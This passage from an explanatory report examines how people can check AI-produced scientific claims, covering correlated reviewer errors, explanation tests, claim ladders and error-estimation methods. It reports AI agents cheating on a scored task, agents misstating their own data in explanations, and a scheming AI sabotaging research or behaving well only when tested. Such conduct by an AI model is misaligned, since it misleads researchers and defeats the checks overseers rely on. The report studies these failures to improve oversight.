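In mathematics this has already happened, though partly for avoidable reasons. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, put the length of an ordinary written version at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary. However, human experts were able to unpack an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

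For claims about the physical world or about AI systems, AI work that people cannot interpret is still a prediction. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude spent a combined 800 hours looking for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. The company's researchers could still interpret what the agents did and why, but warned that later work might become an "alien science". No proof checker could certify such work.

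### Nine reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose nine reviewers each judge whether a claim is right, and each is correct 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{9-k}\approx 0.98.$$

Suppose all nine reviewers are always wrong about the same 15% of claims. Each can still be 80% accurate overall by being right about roughly 94% of the rest, but the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time. Adding more reviewers who are wrong about the same claims would not raise that limit.

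The effect on unanimous verdicts is larger. With independent errors, about one unanimous verdict in 260,000 would be wrong. With the shared blind spot, the nine agree on the right answer for about 49% of claims and on the wrong one for 15%, so about 23% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. A tenth reviewer who is also 80% accurate but errs independently of the nine would help more than any number of additional copies. When all ten agreed, they would be wrong about 7% of the time.

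Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested real panels. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors have no relation to another's, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A panel of $n$ judges with average correlation $\rho$ is worth roughly

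$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2$$

independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, when independent errors would have given about 94%. Agreement still meant something. When all nine agreed they were wrong 9% of the time, and when any of them disagreed the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

Other researchers have found similar or stronger correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used newer models from three companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) covers detecting fake images in legal evidence.

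| Source | Task | Correlation between models | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging whether a sentence follows | 0.39 on average | Not measured directly |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 on average | Not measured |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | 0.77 on average | 0.1 to 0.3 between people, from other research |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Spotting fake images | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model |

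The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, two models that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 5% of them, instead of 0.6%. Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the number of independent votes the group was worth, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%.

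This is the best supported of the four claims, but it is less clear that models share more errors than scientists do. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six votes, but the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share could not count as an error. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, come closer to research by having 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably led them to the same prominent issues. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

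### Volume, speed, reputation and deception

The dispute over phosphine on Venus mostly concerns three sets of observations, and a few teams could reanalyse each in detail. AI agents may produce far too many results for that, and AI systems may also review them. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Having so many results also makes shared assumptions harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each conclude that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

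The mistaken report of water on K2-18 b went uncorrected for about four years, but it harmed nobody, and astronomers could wait for the Webb telescope. An AI developer with a new model ready for release may not wait, and a wrong safety assessment could do damage before anyone finds the mistake. AI agents can also speed up checking, but only the part that doesn't depend on a slow experiment or a human decision.

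Reputation works differently too. Astronomers who publish a doubtful claim may struggle to get more telescope time, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model has no career to protect, although its developer has a reputation to lose. But a model can build a track record much faster than a scientist can. Every copy of the model shares that record, though a new version has to establish its own.

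Astronomers also rarely have to consider whether someone is trying to fool them. Ripples in a radio telescope don't change to get past a test. LIGO's planted signal was a deliberate fake, but the organisers always meant to reveal it, whereas a scheming AI would not reveal what it had done. Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that such an AI might sabotage its research, withhold good ideas or behave well only in tests. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues does not depend on deception, which would add to the problems they describe.

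### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone judging a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most real evaluations do both. For example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

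When reviewers can't judge an output, they need to know more about the process that produced it. In some ways, an AI system is easier to study than a scientist.

An AI can redo its work with no memory of the first attempt, whereas the team that reported phosphine can't forget where the line should be and analyse the spectrum afresh. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 errors in AI-written proofs, and new attempts resolved all 26. Reruns are better at exposing random errors than errors the model tends to repeat. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The models also made four attempts at each question in sets of four closely related questions, and on average they got all 16 attempts right in 85.8% of sets. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would do so only about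 61% of the time. The errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, where another attempt would often fail too.

Unlike an astronomer, a model will also answer the five-hundredth question about a calculation as readily as the first, but its answers may not describe what it did. When Wu removed models' earlier reasoning, they failed to notice more than half of the swapped preferences, and under explicit social pressure they almost always accepted the swap. People did worse even without any pressure, so scientists' accounts of their own judgments deserve some doubt too.

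Planted tests are much easier to repeat with AI than with people. LIGO's full rehearsal was a single trial, while a developer could plant 1,000 errors for a model to find. If the model caught them all, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of errors of that kind. For harder problems, Carlsmith suggests training a model on the easiest level of difficulty and testing it on the next. Success there would be some evidence that the skill will carry over to a third level that people can't check. A scheming model could defeat this method by performing well only where it expected a check.

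Finally, researchers can partly inspect a model's internal workings, which they can't do with a colleague. Carlsmith points out that a tool that showed what a model was trying to do would provide strong evidence even if nobody could judge the model's output. Weaker tools could help by ruling out some forms of deception. For now, such inspection is more a research goal than a dependable check.

### Where the two sides disagree

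Before the paper came out, one of its authors, Jacob Pfau, raised the problem of correlated errors with Jan Leike, who proposed using AI assistants to help people judge harder work. Leike agreed that it was a concern but expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. Their reviews would give them feedback they could use to change the agents' instructions and avoid the shared errors. Leike also thought that most small judgment calls in a research project don't matter much.

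Anthropic's experiment with nine agents supports this reply. Without different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and giving each one a different vague suggestion fixed much of the problem. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They also found the limits of the agents' best method through a further test on a production model, where it produced no significant improvement.

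All of this happened on a task with an objective score, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judgments that have none. People can't change an agent's instructions to avoid an error they haven't noticed, and choosing which results are important is also a judgment that could be wrong. Another reply to the paper is that people will trust AI results less. That would make AI research less useful, but it would not necessarily lead to false confidence. However, it is hard to know how much to discount ten papers that may all share the same flaw.

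Carlsmith takes a position between the two, arguing that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments expose mistakes. In Carlsmith's view, AI could do much of this work and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experiments correct errors but doubt that anyone can tell whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to the final safety judgment.

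Some experiments proposed by Bowkis and colleagues could help settle this. In one, AI agents hide errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers with AI assistance try to find them. Leike's position would be stronger if the reviewers found nearly all the errors, and if they missed no more in AI research than in similar human research. It would be weaker if they missed a growing share as models improved. In another proposed experiment, agents work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended.

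Tracking how much successive models' errors overlap would also help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. If that continues, a panel of better models could be right more often, but its agreement could become less useful for finding the remaining mistakes.

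## Procedures for accepting or holding back an AI's claim

Reviewers who can't check an AI's claim against the truth can often still test the explanation that comes with it. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) found AI agents that got a right answer for a wrong reason. The paper proposes a test that takes few resources and can expose this.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Eulig gave agents a simulator of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light, and the agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish the two particles. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, because much of a muon's light arrives in a sharp leading edge.

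None of the five agents that started without hints found a measure that worked at every distance. Three of them calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates the particles well. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons have the sharper leading edge, which is the reverse of the truth. An electron event produces about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so a few late ones stretch its duration and leave most of the others in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the measure was 0.51 for each.

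Another five agents received a false hint about electrons, and all five tested and rejected it. One of them then defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the spread was 6.7 nanoseconds in its own results. Evidently, an agent that is honest about one piece of evidence can still be careless about another.

Eulig found a wrong mechanism behind a right-looking result in 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The study shows that this failure happens but does not establish how often, because one person classified the episodes, they all used the same simulator, and newer models have since replaced all three. Instructing the agents to challenge their own conclusions did not reliably help. The failure occurred in none of the five Claude episodes with those instructions, but in both of the Gemini episodes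 with them.

### Testing the explanation under new conditions

In Eulig's check, a reviewer turns the agent's explanation into a directional prediction, such as "electrons will show the larger spread". The reviewer tests it under conditions that the agent did not use to justify the claim, and sends the claim to a person if the prediction fails. One Gemini agent had argued that electrons should always show the larger spread, but in its own data muons showed the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres. Testing that prediction therefore required no new simulation, though other cases might need one extra run.

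This check flagged four of the seven faulty episodes. Eulig caught the other three by calculating the known good measure from the same data, which a reviewer of a real discovery could not do. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven does not show how often the checks would catch faults in new episodes. A wrong mechanism can still pass if its predictions are correct in every case tested.

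A correct claim can also fail a test. At 25 metres, the good measure averaged 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons over about 500 events each, a difference smaller than its standard error. Even if that difference is real, a single run of 50 events would put the particles in the wrong order more than a third of the time. The reviewer should choose conditions where the predicted difference is large compared with the noise.

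Some users don't need the explanation. A program that sorts particles at 10 metres works there whatever the agent believes about leading edges. Eulig accepts that checking results is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test. Scientific claims usually extend beyond the tested conditions.

When reviewers have no simulator or new data, Eulig suggests using limit cases where the answer is known. For example, a formula for how much starlight a planet's atmosphere absorbs should give zero for a planet without air. Limit cases catch only crude mistakes. Reviewers can also withhold some of the existing data from the agent, but if they withhold half of one transit, both halves would share the same detector errors. A simulator has a similar weakness, because it contains only the processes somebody programmed into it. If none of these checks is possible, the explanation remains a proposal,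 and the claim should cover only the conditions the agent observed. Asking another model to review the reasoning is a poor substitute because, as Eulig warns, it may endorse an argument that is coherent but wrong.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Li proposes a "claim ladder" that limits what a team may say according to the evidence it has.

| Level | What the team may say | Evidence required |
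|---|---|---|
| L0 | An AI proposed a possible mechanism | Consistency with the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests against baselines |
| L2 | It holds in our experiment | Controls and statistics |
| L3 | Independent data support it | Another laboratory, group of subjects or dataset |
| L4 | It holds up when researchers intervene | Interventions and negative controls |
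| L5 | It holds generally, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| L6 | It can support a drug, material or other use | Safety, effectiveness and outside validation |

Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, proposed existing drugs as treatments for a type of leukaemia, and some of them acted against tumour cells in the laboratory. This result supports a claim about those cells, at roughly L2, while "AI discovers leukaemia treatment" would be L6. Li thinks much of the evidence from AI research systems lies around L1 to L3, but public statements tend towards L4 to L6. The limits also apply to titles and press releases, which can imply more than the paper says. A team that has claimed too much can collect more evidence or weaken its wording.

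The ladder takes little effort to use, but Li presents it as a concept and has not tested whether it makes claims more accurate. Like the grading scales for life detection, it shows which tests a claim has passed but not how many explanations remain unexamined. For example, the Keck Array's data were independent of BICEP2's, so they could have raised the claim of gravitational waves to L3 even though the signal could still have come from dust.

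Software can enforce such limits. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-imaging platform that bars its agents from calling a result externally validated without support from an outside dataset, or mechanistic without causal or similar evidence. A result also stays "exploratory" until it holds up when the method of analysis changes. The phosphine line on Venus would have stayed exploratory, because it nearly vanished when Snellen's team changed the polynomial.

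Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, grades how well other people can reproduce an AI-assisted calculation. At the fifth of six levels, a researcher rebuilds the analysis with a different AI agent, and the results have to fall within ranges that the original team published in advance. At the sixth, independent researchers do the same and publicly confirm it. Because the ranges are published first, nobody can decide afterwards that a mismatch is close enough. Rebuilding the analysis can expose a bug that one agent introduced, but not a faulty observation or a bug that several agents share, and Barnes stresses that even the top level does not show that a result is true. Barnes's software supports only the first three levels so far. It is still an open question whether checking AI-written analysis takes more effort than the AI saves.

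### Records of claims and evidence

A claim that met the standard when a team published it may have to be withdrawn later. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that AI research systems keep a log that people and agents can add to but not rewrite. Each claim has its own entry, with links to the evidence for it and to the person or program that checked it. In one of their examples, a draft gives a score of 87.4 where the results table has 84.7, and a checking program marks the claim as failed. In an ordinary log, the same mistake might be hard to find among hundreds of model calls.

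If new evidence contradicts a claim, the team adds a log entry withdrawing it and leaves the original entry in place, so readers can find every later result that relied on the claim. With such a log, A-Lab's critics could have seen whether the claim that a material was new came from the X-ray measurement, the software's interpretation of it, the comparison with known compounds, or the rule for calling something new.

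The log would not show whether that rule was a good one. It would also take work to maintain and could expose private data, and each field would have to decide what to record. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with the log than without it, but have not yet done so.

Ma proposes that authors do more of this work themselves by making maps of their claims and evidence. Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some careless work, and that AI has weakened this filter. If an author spends ten hours on a map that saves every reader two hours, five readers together save as much time as the author spent. Ma's prototype flags claims that an author has marked as supported without attaching any support, and lets a reviewer attach an objection to a single claim.

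Ma acknowledges that dishonest authors could produce plausible maps, that journals might add work for authors without reducing it for reviewers, and that nobody has yet fully tested the savings. Ma also expects AI agents to do much of the mapping, but if maps become as easy to produce as papers, requiring one will not restore the lost filter, though a map could still make a weak link easier to find.

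### Choosing which papers people read

An AI research system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours in early 2026. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who oversee such systems and tries it on the first 103 papers. The dashboard groups papers by topic, collects the criticisms in their AI-written reviews, and plots each paper's novelty against its review score. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work or lacked proper statistics. A supervisor who sees the same fault in dozens of papers can correct the system instead of correcting each paper.

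The dashboard is less reliable for picking out individual papers. About three-quarters of them scored between 5 and 6, so the scores hardly distinguish them. The novelty measure depends on how rare a paper's keywords are among FARS's own papers, so an old idea could look new if FARS had not written about it. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound. Experts have not yet formally evaluated the dashboard.

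*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what such a tool leaves behind. If a fraction $\pi$ of all claims are wrong, people review a fraction $b$ of the claims, and those contain a fraction $R$ of the errors, then the error rate among the unreviewed claims is

$$\frac{\pi(1-R)}{1-b}.$$

A team might have 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and enough staff to review 200. If the tool puts 60 of the wrong claims among those 200, the other 800 contain 40 errors, a rate of 5%. Choosing the 200 at random would leave the rate at 10%. But to calculate these rates, the team needs to know how many of the claims are wrong.

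### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

Reviewers can estimate that number without an answer key by planting errors of their own. Suppose they plant 40 errors in a set of AI reports, and the people checking the reports catch 30 of them, along with 12 real errors. A detection rate of 75% suggests that the reports originally contained

$$\frac{12}{30/40} = 16$$

real errors, so about four remain. LIGO's injections and the trials of journal reviewers measured detection rates in the same way. Programmers call the method fault seeding, and *Software Quality*, an article on testing programs, credits it to Harlan Mills of IBM. The result is rough with numbers this small. Catching 30 of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 60% to 86%, which by itself puts the total between 14 and 20.

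A bigger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the real ones. If the checkers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they found are 30% of 40, so 28 remain rather than the four estimated from the planted errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one planted error changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one part of a paper while the results still give 2.25. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages, but can't catch a missing alternative explanation that way because no passage contradicts it.

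Planted errors can also be too hard to detect, which makes the estimate of missed errors too high. In a study of computer programs, Andrews found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults made by small automatic changes to the code were similar to real ones.

The organisers should also keep the number of planted errors secret. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.4 how many errors to expect in a text. Its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

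The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives another estimate, and needs no plants. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

This estimate fails if both reviewers are unable to recognise the same errors. Suppose the reports contain 60 errors, 30 of which neither reviewer can recognise. If the reviewers work independently and find two-thirds and one-half of the other 30, their lists will again have 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common. The estimate will still be 30, and the lists will contain no evidence of the errors that neither reviewer can recognise. Two AI models with similar training are especially likely to have this problem.

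Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

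Reviewers who look for different things make the estimate too high instead. If one checks the statistics and the other the chemistry, their lists might share only three errors, and the estimate would rise to 100. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, people and AI systems mostly flagged different paragraphs, so pairing a person with a model could inflate the estimate.

False alarms also inflate the estimated total. If five of the second reviewer's 15 errors are not real, but everything else on the lists is, the correct total is 20 instead of 30. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they counted links between files rather than errors. They compared a complete list of links from the compiled code with the results of a text search. About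 18% of the search's matches were false, and the overlap method overestimated the number of links by 22%. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before using the formula.

### Acting before a claim is settled

Even after these checks, people often have to decide what to do while a claim is still uncertain. They can start by stating a probability that it is right. If acting on a right claim gains $G$ and acting on a wrong one loses $L$, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability exceeds

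$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

A laboratory test that could return 20 times its cost is worth running on a claim with only a 5% chance of being right. If a treatment would do four times as much harm when the claim is wrong as good when it is right, using it requires more than an 80% chance that the claim is right. The same claim about a new enzyme could therefore justify the test but not the treatment. The probability is a judgment and may be only a range. But if everyone's estimate lies between 10% and 40%, they can agree to run the test and withhold the treatment without settling on a number.

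The people making the claim should also say in advance what observation would make them give it up. For dimethyl sulfide on K2-18 b, they could list the wavelengths where the mid-infrared features must recur, and say how many failures to find them would count against the gas being present. Otherwise they can too easily adjust the claim afterwards, as the team that reported phosphine on Venus did when it proposed that the amount of gas had changed between its observations.

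Until that observation arrives, people should prefer steps they can undo. In November 2026, Takamatsu deleted eight items from a shared copy of the Riemann hypothesis proof because a text search found no uses of them. At least one was in use, and the code stopped compiling. Three minutes after the deletion took effect, another change restored six of the items. The mistake did little harm because the old version still existed. But a developer who publishes a model's weights because of a mistaken safety claim can't recall every copy.

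One objection is that this checking will delay useful discoveries. Barnes, who wants more checking, thinks trusting AI too little to publish good work is arguably worse than trusting it too much. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die before a working drug reaches them.

Whether to delay acting on a claim in order to check it depends on how much is lost if the claim is wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are right, and acting on each of those immediately gains 10 units. A check exposes 30 of the 40 wrong claims and rejects no right ones, but the delay reduces the gain from each right claim to 9. If $c$ is the loss from acting on a wrong claim, acting immediately yields $600 - 40c$ and checking first yields $540 - 10c$. Checking first is better when $c$ is more than 2, a fifth of the gain from acting immediately on a right claim. When the loss is smaller than that, it is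 better to act first and check later.

Most of these procedures need not delay publication either. Anthropic could announce a repeating pattern in viral DNA as soon as it had the sequences, if it claimed only that the pattern existed. Other laboratories could then begin testing what the enzyme does. The objection is strongest when the only available check takes years and the benefit is urgent. A small trial that people can stop is then often better than full use or waiting.
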